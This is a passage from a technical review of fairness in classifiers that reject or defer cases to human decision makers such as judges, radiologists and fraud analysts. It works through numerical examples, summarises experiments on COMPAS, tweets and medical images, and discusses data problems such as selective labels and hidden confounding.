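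The last two rows are equally accurate and equally fair by the chosen measure, but defendants would care which system was used. One treats both groups as harshly as the judge treats group B, and the other treats both as leniently as the judge treats group A. The constraint requires only that the two groups' shares match, so someone still has to decide what the share should be.

The best classifier thresholds in this example are 0.44 for group A and 0.56 for group B. Nobody scores between them, so they change no answers here, but they would with finer scores. The classifier on its own already calls half of each group high-risk with a single threshold of 0.5, so developers who tested it alone would see no reason to change the threshold.

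The rule can also limit gaps in error rates. To equalise false negative rates, for instance, it applies the charge only to correct positive answers. Randomness also makes the best rule easier to find. Charusaie and Samadi prove that without randomness, finding the best rule under a cap on the human's caseload can be computationally intractable. But randomness also means that identical defendants may face different decision makers.

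### Why fair parts can make an unfair system

Training a fair classifier, checking that the human is fair and then learning when to defer can still fail to produce a fair system. Charusaie and Samadi show this with an example that has four equally common kinds of case, two in each group, where the true answer is always yes.

| Case | Classifier | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first kind | Right | Wrong | Right |
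| Group 1, second kind | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Group 2, first kind | Right | Right | Right |
| Group 2, second kind | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The classifier and the human each have a false negative rate of 50% in both groups, so neither favours a group. The best system combining them has a rate of 0% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. This is because they make mistakes on different cases in group 1, so each can decide the cases the other would get wrong, but they make mistakes on the same cases in group 2. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, call it complementarity when a human and an algorithm together do better than either alone. Here only group 1 benefits from it, which can't be discovered by testing the classifier and the human separately. Any fair system built from these two would have to have a false negative rate of 50% in group 1 as well,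 which is levelling down again.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) had already shown that fair classifiers can combine into an unfair system, and that seemingly unfair ones can combine into a fair one. Two groups with the same average chance in each decision can have different chances once the decisions are combined. Suppose a college admits every applicant from one group with a probability of 75%. In an equally qualified second group, it admits half the applicants with a probability of 50% and the other half with certainty, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 94% of the first group get into at least one, but only 88% of the second.

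*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studies hiring, where a candidate must pass one stage to reach the next. If minority candidates are three times as likely as majority candidates to get an interview, but a third as likely to get an offer once interviewed, the two effects cancel out. Multiplying the ratios in this way works only if fairness at both stages is measured among people qualified for the job. It can fail if fairness at the first stage is instead measured among people who deserve an interview on paper, because a good worker may have a poor CV.

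In a deferral system, a group's error rate is a weighted average:

share kept × classifier's error rate on kept cases + share passed × human's error rate on passed cases

Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of the cases it keeps and the human errs on 30% of the cases passed on, in both groups. If the classifier passes on 20% of group A's cases and 60% of group B's, the system's error rates are 14% for group A and 22% for group B. The system is less accurate for group B because more of that group's cases go to the human, even though the classifier and the human each have the same error rate for both groups. The abstention rule determines how many of each group's cases go to the human and which ones, so developers need to choose it together with the classifier's thresholds.

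A rule that is fair between the listed groups may also be unfair within them. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser that bids more to reach women because a seller of household goods keeps outbidding it for mothers. The advertiser can then reach equal shares of men and women but still miss the mothers. A deferral rule could similarly equalise error rates for women and men while sending mothers' cases to someone who judges them badly.

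Charusaie and Samadi tested their joint method on COMPAS, using real predictions from people who had read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants. The method produced a smaller gap in positive decisions between white and non-white defendants than either Madras and colleagues' penalty or Mozannar and Sontag's method with adjusted thresholds. It was not necessarily more accurate when the gap didn't matter. On census data, with a simulated human who was right about 85% of white people and 60% of others, the gaps in error rates stayed within the chosen limits on new cases.

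The rules above assume that the classifier knows each person's group, which a hospital may not record. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) criticises an earlier fair deferral method for needing this information once deployed, and proposes a system for medical images that works without it.

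## How are the two compared, and what did the experiments find?

The way researchers count passed cases can decide whether a system looks fair. Suppose a classifier handles 100 people in each of two groups, all of them true negatives, such as defendants who will not reoffend. In each group it wrongly flags 10, correctly clears 40 and passes 50 to a judge. The judge wrongly flags 20 of those 50 in group A and 5 in group B. There are then three candidates for the false positive rate:

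| Measure | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rate | Wrong flags among the cases the classifier decided | 10/50 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Unconditional rate | The classifier's wrong flags among all cases, so a pass counts as correct | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |
| System rate | Wrong flags by the classifier or the judge, among all cases | 30/100 = 30% | 15/100 = 15% |

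The groups fare equally well on the first two measures, but on the system rate, a defendant in group A is twice as likely to end up wrongly flagged.

Canetti and colleagues used the conditional rate for their COMPAS results. Using it requires no assumption about whether a pass is good or bad for the person, or whether the next decision will be right, though they concede that this neutrality is "itself, a value judgement". The unconditional rate suits a next stage that is very accurate, such as a doctor ordering a better test. The two rates can differ a lot. If a classifier flags half of all true negatives, its unconditional rate is 50% whatever it does with the other half. Its conditional rate is 50% if it clears the other half and 100% if it passes them all.

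The unconditional rate equals the system rate if the judge never wrongly flags anyone, and the conditional rate equals it if the judge errs on the passed cases as often as the classifier errs on the ones it keeps. Canetti and colleagues also mention counting the true negatives that the classifier clears, which in effect treats every pass as a mistake. This measure gives 60% in both groups, which would be the system rate if the judge flagged everybody. The classifier's behaviour alone therefore shows only that the system rate is between 10% and 60%.

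Researchers have to compare rejecting with deferring by the system rate, because the two differ in what happens to the passed cases. Two rules will pass different cases, so testing both on the same data requires the human's decision and the true answer for every case. Such data are scarce, and most of the experiments below simulate the human.

### Comparing at the same abstention rate

Researchers compare the two approaches at equal abstention rates because, if the human is more accurate than the classifier, almost any rule looks better when it passes more cases to the human.

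In the earlier example with four blocks of 100 cases, the classifier alone makes 80 errors. If it may pass 100 cases to the human, a rejecting classifier picks them from the 200 it is unsure about, half from each group on average, and the system makes about 75 errors. A deferring classifier passes the 100 unsure cases in group A, and the system makes 60. If each must pass 200 cases, rejecting gives 70 errors and deferring gives 62. Deferring gives fewer errors than rejecting at both rates, but it does worse with 200 passes than with 100 because the human doesn't help on the additional cases.

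Total errors don't show which groups benefit, so some studies also report each group's abstention rate and the accuracy of the worst-off group. The abstention rates show how a rule adapts to the decision maker. The worst-off group's accuracy shows whether the average improved while a small group did worse. A low abstention rate also needs checking, since Soen and colleagues warn that a system can keep too many cases on which its own classifier is unreliable.

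### What passing a case changes

Comparing the system's accuracy with the classifier's understates the effect of passing, because the comparison includes cases the classifier didn't pass. In the hospital example from the start, the doctor made 80 mistakes on the 200 passed patients, where the classifier might have made 100. The system would then be only 2 percentage points more accurate than the classifier over all 1,000 patients, but the doctor would be 10 points more accurate than the classifier on the passed patients.

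Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat the 10 points as the causal effect of deferring. They compare passing a case to the human with giving a patient a drug in a trial. Developers can usually run the classifier on the passed cases to see what it would have answered, whereas nobody can see how a treated patient would have done without the drug. The effect is the human's accuracy on the passed cases minus the classifier's. Multiplying it by the abstention rate gives the change in the system's accuracy (10 points × 20% = 2 points).

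When an auditor can't get the classifier's answers for passed cases, for instance because the owner won't release them, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design. Many classifiers give each case a number for how much the human is likely to help, and pass every case above a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, except that the human decided the ones above it. The difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates the effect of passing a borderline case. If the effect is positive, the classifier should pass more cases. At the best threshold, the effect should be close to zero.

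This design assumes that neither the human's accuracy nor the classifier's would jump at the threshold. Auditors can sometimes show that the assumption is false but can never confirm it. The estimate also applies only to cases near the threshold.

Palomba and colleagues tried both approaches with seven methods on one simulated dataset and four real ones, looking most closely at the most accurate method for each dataset. When that method passed 10% of cases to the human, the human was about 27 percentage points more accurate than the classifier on those cases in a set of everyday photographs, and 30 points more accurate in a set of offensive tweets. For chest X-rays, the effect peaked at 21 points, when 20% of cases were passed. For pictures of galaxies, there was no statistically reliable gain however many cases were passed, and passing more than 30% made the results worse because the classifier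 was more accurate than people. The regression discontinuity estimates on real data were mostly too imprecise to be useful, partly because the test sets were small.

Palomba and colleagues also estimated the effect of deferring on the chest X-rays separately for men and women. For men, it reached 26 points and was statistically significant at most abstention rates. For women, it was positive but smaller, and never significant. They conclude that deferring benefited male patients but not female patients, which goes further than the evidence. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they set a very strict bar for significance, and a real but smaller benefit for women could easily fail to meet it. They also don't report a test of the difference between the two effects. The result is still a good reason to break such figures down by group, since the system's overall accuracy would not have shown the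 difference.

### The original experiments

Madras and colleagues ran the first experiments that compare rejecting with deferring on the system's final decisions. They used two datasets:

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Whether a patient has a Charlson index above zero (a measure of serious illness) |
| Groups for fairness | Black and non-black | Over and under 70 |
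| Training and test cases | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |
| Extra fact for the decision maker | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's main type of condition, such as stroke |
| Error rate of the classifier | 29% | 21% |
| Error rate of the accurate decision maker | 24% | 16% |

The classifiers and decision makers were all neural networks, but the decision makers also received the extra fact. Madras and colleagues built three kinds of decision maker. The first was accurate and took no account of fairness. They made the second highly biased by reversing the sign of the fairness penalty in its training, which rewarded unequal error rates. They made the third inconsistent by reversing 30% of its decisions about one subgroup (defendants below the average age in COMPAS and male patients in Heritage Health), so it was less accurate overall than the classifier.

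When the decision maker was accurate, deferring gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds than rejecting did. Rejecting also beat a classifier that decided every case, because a rejecting system could use the decision maker's extra knowledge too. Deferring's advantage over rejecting was much larger among systems that passed many cases to the decision maker. Madras and colleagues infer that most of this gain was in fairness, because the decision maker already gave both systems high accuracy. The deferring classifier had learned to compensate for some of the decision maker's unfairness.

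Deferring kept its advantage when the decision maker was highly biased, and the abstention rates show how. Madras and colleagues trained over 1,000 versions of the classifiers on COMPAS with different penalties. The deferring classifiers almost always passed fewer than 20% of cases to the biased decision maker, and they did so at different rates for the two racial groups. The rejecting classifiers, by design, behaved the same way as they did with the accurate decision maker.

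For the inconsistent decision maker, Madras and colleagues compared the accuracy of rejecting and deferring at equal abstention rates, without a fairness penalty. Deferring was more accurate at every rate. With rejecting, the first 10% of passes were not much more useful than the last 10%, whereas with deferring, roughly the first 40% of passes improved the system's accuracy. The best systems were more accurate than either the classifier or the decision maker alone. Deferring did better because it passed more of the older defendants and female patients, whom the decision maker judged reliably, and fewer of the people for whom some of the decision maker's decisions were reversed.

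With a fairness penalty added to this last experiment, the rejecting systems did about as well as a classifier that never abstained. Rejecting may therefore have almost no benefit if the next decision maker is unreliable.

Madras and colleagues also split each dataset into four subgroups, by race and age in COMPAS and by age and sex in Heritage Health, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the four. The most accurate deferring systems also had the highest minimum, so in these tests deferring improved average accuracy without making the worst-off subgroup worse off. They call this a "natural fairness property" and leave its explanation to later work. Part of the explanation may be that the people most at risk were those the decision maker judged badly, and keeping their cases away from that decision maker raises both the minimum and the average.

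### How much these results show

No human took part in any of these experiments. Madras and colleagues say that real decisions are difficult to obtain and evaluate, and describe their data as "semi-synthetic".

The extra fact in COMPAS, whether a defendant reoffended violently, is also one that no judge could have. It reveals the answer for defendants who did, but not for the rest, who may have reoffended without violence. This is a good way to create a decision maker who knows more about some cases than others, but the 5-point advantage over the classifier depends on information from the future. Heritage Health is more realistic, because a doctor would normally know a patient's main condition. However, the Charlson index is calculated from a patient's diagnoses, so the extra fact is an unusually strong clue to the answer.

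The inconsistent decision maker also made the classifier's task easy because its unreliability depended on a single recorded fact, age or sex, which the classifier received as input. A real judge might err more with defendants who seem nervous, or late in the day, and a classifier given only the file could not learn to adjust for that.

Madras and colleagues report most of the gains as curves, with few exact figures. For the tests with the accurate and biased decision makers, they plot only the settings that no other setting beat on both accuracy and fairness. They picked these settings using the test data, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is. This probably doesn't explain the gap between deferring and rejecting, since the settings for both were picked the same way, but a hospital that had to choose one setting in advance should expect smaller gains than the curves show.

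These experiments are good evidence that the method works as designed when the decision maker's errors follow a pattern visible in the data, but weak evidence about how often real decision makers err in such patterns.

### Experts who are better with some groups

Mozannar and Sontag ran two further tests with simulated experts whose accuracy depended on the kind of case. One used chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. In the main version, the simulated radiologist was always right about patients with a support device, such as a chest tube, and right about 70% of the others. They chose this setup because a radiologist may know more about patients who already have a medical history.

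They compared three ways to choose which scans to pass to the radiologist. The first used the classifier's confidence alone, which is rejecting. The second used separate estimates of the classifier's and the radiologist's accuracy, and the third was their own jointly trained method. They scored each system by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. For all five conditions tested, the joint method did best at every level of coverage, separate estimates came second and confidence alone came last. The joint method's best AUC was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the best from separate estimates, and its lead over confidence alone was roughly twice as large.

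In another version, the radiologist was correct for 70% of patients, whether or not they had a device. Separate estimates then did no better than confidence alone, as the theory predicts when the decision maker's error rate is constant.

Mozannar and Sontag's other test gave less encouraging results on fairness. It used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A language model sorted the tweets into those written in African-American English and the rest. For each group, they measured the share of harmless tweets that a system wrongly flagged. The table gives the difference between the two groups, in percentage points, for three simulated experts.

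| Expert's accuracy, African-American English / other tweets | Classifier alone | Expert alone | Joint method | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 23 | 3 | 29 | 45 |
| 75% / 90% | 23 | 7 | 37 | 41 |
| 90% / 75% | 23 | 8 | 23 | 15 |

With all three experts, both deferring methods were more accurate (90% to 93%) than the classifier alone (88%). But separate estimates doubled the gap with the first expert, who was equally accurate on both dialects, and both methods widened it substantially with the expert who was worse on African-American English. The gap narrowed only with separate estimates and the expert who was worse on the other tweets, perhaps because that expert's mistakes partly offset the classifier's.

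Neither method included a fairness penalty, so neither was designed to close the gap. The result on real text resembles the invented example of the judge who was lenient with one group and harsh with the other.

### Choosing among several people

Most organisations can pass a case to more than one person, and these people may have different biases. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a classifier together with a "deferrer" that weights the classifier and each human for every case. The final decision is their weighted vote. To save effort, the system can instead draw a small committee, choosing people with high weights more often.

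They propose two fairer versions. The balanced version gives each group's average loss equal weight, however small the group. The minimax version minimises the loss of the worst-off group. For two groups, they prove that the gap in loss between the groups is never larger under the best minimax solution than under the best ordinary one. Neither version requires a person's group as an input once it is in use.

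Their first test with text used 20 simulated experts and about 25,000 tweets, many of which were also in the test above. Fifteen of the experts were less accurate on tweets in African-American English, and the other five were less accurate on other tweets.

| System | Overall accuracy | African-American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Random committee | 84% | 85% | 83% |
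| Ordinary version | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Balanced version | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Minimax version | 98% | 97% | 98% |

The minimax version cut the accuracy gap between the two groups from 10 points to 1 while improving accuracy for both. It also did nearly as well with committees of five.

However, the gap it closed came mainly from the classifier. Although three-quarters of the experts were biased against African-American English, a random committee was about equally accurate on both dialects, so there was little human bias left to correct. With committees of five, the system also relied mostly on people, consulting the classifier on only about a quarter of the tweets. The test shows that choosing people carefully helps, but it doesn't show how much deferring adds to rejecting, because none of the baselines was a rejecting classifier.

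Keswani and colleagues then collected real judgements from 170 crowd workers on 1,471 tweets, with about ten workers for each tweet. The workers were right 77% of the time on average, but individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%.

| System | Overall accuracy | African-American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| Ordinary version | 85% | 83% | 87% |
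| Balanced version | 84% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax version | 85% | 83% | 87% |

Accuracy rose for both dialects, but the gap between them stayed at 4 points and changed direction. The fairer versions did no better than the ordinary one. A simple majority vote of the workers was about 87% accurate overall, at least as good as any of the trained systems.

The workers may also have had little individual bias for the system to correct. Of the 170, 75 were more accurate on tweets in African-American English, by 7.1 points on average, and 92 were more accurate on the other tweets, by 8.5 points. But each worker judged only 50 to 100 tweets, so even a worker who was equally good at both dialects would show a gap of about 7 to 10 points by chance. The reported differences are therefore about what one would expect from unbiased workers.

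Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that having few past judgements per worker made it hard to tell the workers apart. When limited to a committee, the system needed about 60 members to match or beat the classifier alone. The experiment is valuable because it uses real people, but it supports the claim that people can improve on a classifier more strongly than the claim that deferring can correct their biases.

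### Medical images

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tests a more elaborate system, PecMan, on four public collections of medical images. PecMan trains a separate classifier for each group of patients, such as men and women. Based only on the image, a gate sends each case to one or more of these classifiers, a clinician, or a combination, and another component combines their answers.

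The study compares PecMan with other systems at every level of coverage, from a clinician involved in every case to a clinician involved in none. It averages both the AUC and a version of the AUC lowered when accuracy differs between groups over these levels. The table gives the second score, out of 100, for PecMan and two deferring systems, one with no fairness penalty and one with a penalty like that of Madras and colleagues.

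| Images | Groups | Deferring, no fairness penalty | Deferring with fairness penalty | PecMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Men, women | 90.6 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Mammograms (CMMD) | Up to 55, over 55 | 82.5 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Men, women | 90.3 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | White, non-white | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92.2 |

PecMan had the highest score on all four, by a statistically significant margin each time. Plain accuracy did not drop. On the skin images, for example, PecMan's average AUC was 97.6, compared with 94.0 for deferring with a fairness penalty.

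Part of PecMan's advantage comes from combining a clinician's answer with those of its classifiers, rather than from deferring. Even when a clinician looked at every image, PecMan beat the clinician alone, which a system that must hand the whole decision to either the clinician or a classifier can't do.

The clinicians were again simulated. They were right on 98% of the skin images and 95% of both sets of chest X-rays. Their mistakes were random and their accuracy was the same for every group, so these three tests contain no human bias, and PecMan could only make up for unfairness in the classifiers. Only the simulated mammogram readers differed in accuracy by group, at 92% for patients up to 55 and 98% for older ones. The mammogram test is therefore the closest to testing whether PecMan can correct a biased human, and PecMan's lead over deferring with a fairness penalty was smallest there,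 at 1.1 points. The study says that its simulated clinicians don't fully reflect real behaviour and calls for tests with real ones.

### Tests with real professionals

No published experiment appears to have tested whether deferring can correct the biases of real professionals, such as judges deciding on bail or doctors reading scans. The nearest tests used lay people. Keswani and colleagues used crowd workers, and Charusaie and Samadi used people's predictions about COMPAS defendants. Palomba and colleagues cite two deferring systems in medical practice, but they don't present either as a way to correct bias. One scores stages of sleep, which can leave doctors more time for critical patients, and the other is a pilot that uses a large language model to classify disorders.

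There is a fairly strong case that deferring is more accurate than rejecting when decision makers have uneven skills, because the mathematics predicts it and several simulations support it. The case that deferring makes final decisions fairer is weaker. It rests on simulations in which researchers made bias depend on recorded characteristics, and in the one test here with real people, the fairness terms made no measurable difference.

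## What must be known about the decision maker?

Tests with real professionals are rare partly because deferring requires data that few organisations have. To build a classifier that rejects, developers need past cases and the right answer to each. A classifier that defers also requires enough of the decision maker's decisions on such cases to show where that person makes mistakes.

| Deferring needs | What happens without it |
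|---|---|
| The decision maker's past decisions | Developers can't compute the system loss, so the classifier can only reject |
| Right answers that don't come from the decision maker | The decision maker's bias looks like accuracy |
| Decisions on every kind of case | Developers have to guess how the decision maker would handle the rest |
| Enough decisions in each group | Developers can't tell bias from chance |
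| Each person's group, at least during training | Developers can't measure or penalise gaps between groups |

The number of decisions matters most for small groups. Suppose a doctor errs on 20% of a group's cases and the classifier errs on 15%. In a sample of 50 past cases, the doctor's measured error rate could easily fall between 9% and 31%, so the doctor might look much better or much worse than the classifier. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 17.5% to 22.5%. But if the group makes up 5% of patients, the doctor has to see 20,000 patients to get 1,000 cases from it.

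Developers can reduce total errors without knowing people's group membership, but they need it to compute a fairness penalty. Some fair rules also require knowing each new person's group.

### When the decision maker also supplies the answers

Suppose a hospital's only record of who had a disease is the doctor's own diagnosis. Of 100 patients, 40 have the disease. The doctor finds 25 of them and misses 15, with no false alarms. The record then lists 25 sick patients and matches every one of the doctor's decisions. A classifier that identified all 40 would appear to make 15 mistakes, so a deferral rule fitted to this record would pass those 15 patients to the doctor, who would miss them again.

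Having the classifier decide the cases itself wouldn't help much either, because a classifier trained on the same record learns to miss the same kind of patient. A fairness penalty also wouldn't help much, because the doctor's measured false negative rate is zero in every group.

In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note that many medical images have no definitive label because there was no final pathology. They use software that combines several readers' opinions with a classifier's predictions, and they train only on images where the software's confidence in the consensus is above 0.5.

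A consensus is more accurate than a single reader if the readers make different mistakes. If three readers each err on 20% of yes-or-no cases, independently of one another, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and each reader looks perfect because they always agree with it. Even when the mistakes are independent, readers who help set the answer look better than they are, since each disagrees with the majority on only 16% of cases. Having a separate panel set the answer removes that distortion, but not a bias the whole profession shares.

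### When the decision hides the answer

The selective labels problem arises when the right answer comes from later events, and the decision determines whether anyone sees them. Leitão and colleagues give three examples: a court can observe rearrest only if a judge grants bail, a bank can observe default only if it grants the loan, and a shop can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it accepts it.

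It can make a harsh judge look accurate. In an invented example, a judge decides on bail for 100 defendants in each of two groups, and 30 in each group would reoffend if released.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not reoffend | 60 | 45 |
| Released, reoffended | 10 | 5 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended (unseen) | 10 | 25 |
| Detained, would have reoffended (unseen) | 20 | 25 |
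| Error rate among those released | 14% | 10% |
| Error rate among everyone | 20% | 30% |

The judge is worse with group B than with group A, needlessly detaining 25 people in group B. But the data show only that few of the people released from group B reoffended. The judge therefore appears to be better with group B, and a deferral rule would tend to send the judge more of that group's cases.

Developers can learn something by comparing judges who receive similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants from the same pool and release 70. If 10 of the people the first judge releases reoffend and 6 of the second's do, the second judge released four more people who would not reoffend, and so also detained four fewer people needlessly. Leitão and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, based on how often decision makers say yes and how many positives they let through. This can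 rank judges overall, but a deferral rule must be based on who is better on which cases.

Another approach uses rewards instead of correct answers. A declined purchase earns the shop nothing, whether or not it was fraudulent, so developers can record a reward of zero without knowing the correct answer. This is reasonable for a shop that cares only about revenue, but a court that recorded zero for every detention would be ignoring the harm of detaining people needlessly.

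Developers can also ask experts to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients who have had a cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. Those decisions depend on the same forecasts the model is meant to support, and perhaps on things doctors noticed at the bedside but never recorded. The paper argues that this makes it hard to justify the assumptions needed to estimate the missing outcomes statistically. Expert opinion avoids those assumptions, but if the annotators are as pessimistic about some patients as the treating doctors were, the hospital will again be evaluating doctors against their own beliefs.

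### When the human acted on facts the data lack

Side information, which the human has but the classifier lacks, is one of the main reasons to defer. It doesn't harm the training data if developers know the right answer to every case. If they see only the result of the action the human chose, it causes what statisticians call hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded fact influences both the action and the result.

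Take 100 patients who look identical in the records. The doctor can see that half of them are frail, and gives a drug mostly to those.

| | Took the drug | Recovered | No drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Robust | 10 | 9 (90%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| All | 50 | 29 (58%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |

The drug helps both kinds of patient, but the records show only the bottom row, where it seems to do harm. A classifier trained on these records would withhold the drug from everyone, and 55% of patients would recover, compared with 64% under the doctor's choices.

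Recent methods assume a limit, Λ, on how strongly the missing fact could have influenced the doctor, rather than trying to recover the fact itself. Among patients with the same records, the hidden fact may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Λ. Here the overall odds are 50 to 50, or 1. For frail patients they are 40 to 10, or 4, and for robust patients they are 1/4, so Λ is 4. Given the records and that limit, between 36% and 74% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and between 44% and 81% if nobody did. The ranges overlap, so the data don't show which is better, and a simple rule would defer.

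According to Ghoummaid and Shalit's *When to Act and When to Ask*, Gao and Yin's method (AAAI 2025) chooses the policy that minimises loss under the least favourable reweighting of past cases that Λ allows, with deferral among the options. In a simulation, it beat the human only when the assumed Λ was near the true value, which nobody knows in practice.

Ghoummaid and Shalit's own method assigns a penalty to each option. The penalty for deferring is the lowest plausible result of the action the human didn't take, minus the result the human got, so it is low where the human did well. The method outperformed the human at every value of Λ in the same simulation. They also tested it on data about premature infants, with simulated outcomes and a human designed to decide perfectly whenever the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was 59% of cases. The system did best when it deferred about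 60% of cases. They take this as a sign that it had learned where the human was strong, though the similar percentages don't prove that it deferred those same cases.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that any single result is partly luck. In their example, the cost of deferring is −12 if the patient happens to do well and −4 otherwise. Deferring has the lowest cost in both cases, so their objection concerns noise in training more than the choice itself.

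Their alternative uses only the two ranges. The target probability of deferring is the length of the overlap divided by the length of their combined range. In the drug example, the overlap is 30 percentage points and the combined range is 45, which gives 0.67. A separate formula based on the midpoints gives 0.58 for withholding the drug and 0.42 for giving it. The system picks the largest of the three numbers, so it defers. On the infant data, this method outperformed nearly all the other trained policies and deferred less than a third as often as Ghoummaid and Shalit's.

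However, the target doesn't account for how well the human did. It measures uncertainty about which treatment is better, so a human who misused the hidden facts could receive the same cases as one who used them well. By the definitions used so far, this is closer to rejecting than to deferring. Ghoummaid and Shalit make the same criticism of the simple rule that defers whenever the ranges overlap.

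Both methods also assume that the human who will receive the cases is the one who made the past decisions. Ghoummaid and Shalit say theirs can't directly accommodate anyone else, because the data can't show what would have happened under a different person's choices.

### Learning from ordinary records

Even when the human's decisions are sound, they may not cover the cases needed for training. Leitão and colleagues describe a shop whose analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, those for which the classifier's confidence is lowest. Standard methods for deferring need the analysts' decisions on every training case. Mozannar and Sontag suggested predicting the missing decisions from the available ones, but that can fail when the reviewed purchases differ from the rest.

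A company therefore can't simply turn a rejecting system into a deferring one with the data it already has. It also can't easily update a deferring system with data from its own operation, because no human decides the cases the classifier keeps. A team requires even more data, since the early methods for several experts need every person's decision on every case. If five analysts all review the same purchases, the team gets through a fifth as many as it would by dividing them up.

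A largely overlapping group of researchers later answered part of this critique in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). Their method needs only one analyst's decision per training case. It trains a single model to predict whether a given analyst will be right about a given case, with the analyst's identity as an input. The model can use what it has learned about other analysts to improve its predictions for those with short records, while still treating each analyst differently.

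The method then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, because choosing the best person for each case separately ignores how much work each person can do. Suppose analyst A has a 5% chance of error on one case and 10% on a second, while analyst B has a 10% chance on the first and 40% on the second. A is better at both, but if each can take only one case, A should take the second, because that gives 0.2 expected errors instead of 0.45. Alves and colleagues let managers set each person's limit on the day, so the system can handle absences without retraining. With teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

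Zhang and colleagues control the workload during training instead. They report that small changes to a hand-over cost often make the share of cases the classifier decides fall to 0% or jump to 100%, so they add a penalty whenever that share would be below a chosen target. This controls the workload more reliably, but the target is fixed once training ends.

### Deferring to someone new

A deferral rule fitted to one radiologist may be wrong for another. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, train a system on many experts so that it can adapt to one it has never seen. The system receives a small set of the new expert's past decisions on cases with known answers and uses them to estimate whether this person is more likely than the classifier to be right. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one.

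The simpler alternative is to fit the rule to the average expert. Suppose half of a hospital's radiologists read a certain kind of scan correctly 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, while the classifier is correct 85% of the time. The average radiologist is correct 80% of the time, so a rule based on the average leaves every scan to the classifier and gets 85% right. A rule that uses which radiologist is on duty passes scans to those in the better half and leaves the rest to the classifier, which raises accuracy to 90% if the two halves are on duty equally often.

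The method assumes that the new expert comes from the same population as those in the training data, perhaps because they had similar training. It is also probably weakest at detecting an individual's bias against a small group. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, about five of an expert's 50 past decisions will concern that group, too few to reveal anything but an extreme bias. For that group, the system has to rely mainly on how radiologists generally behave.

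*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need a complete training record. It learns as cases arrive, while people join, leave or become less reliable. After each case, it receives feedback only on the option it chose, so it must sometimes choose at random to learn about the others. Under the paper's assumptions, its average shortfall per case against the best fixed rule shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of the number of cases grows. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes eight times as many cases. In a hospital, some patients would meanwhile go to a less suitable doctor so that the system could learn. The method also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because it needs to know whether each choice was right, and a court can't find out whether it was right to detain someone.

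### Where usable records exist

| Field | Human decisions | Source of the right answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Several readings per image in some collections | A separate panel or a consensus | Few images |
| Fraud review | Reviews of flagged cases | Later events, if the company accepted the case | No decisions on unflagged cases, and little public data |
| Content moderation | Several crowd workers per post | Other annotators' labels | Few decisions per worker |
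| Lending | A decision on each application | Repayment, if the bank lent | Refused applicants |
| Bail | A decision on each defendant | Later conduct, if the judge released the person | Detained defendants |

Radiology comes closest to what deferring needs. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, knew of only two public collections of real decisions suitable for deferring to several experts, and one consists of chest X-rays. It contains only 4,374 images, with readings by 22 experts. A separate team of three radiologists set the correct answers, so no reader helped set the answers they were judged against. Zhang and colleagues used three of the readers, whose accuracy on one finding ranged from about 80% to 94%, which gives a deferral rule real differences to learn. They also used a pathology collection whose three readers were right 88%, 91% and 99% of the time.

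The other collection consists of the tweets that Keswani and colleagues had crowd workers judge. Content moderation has a further difficulty, because whether a post is offensive is a matter of opinion, and the annotators whose labels are treated as correct may share the moderators' biases.

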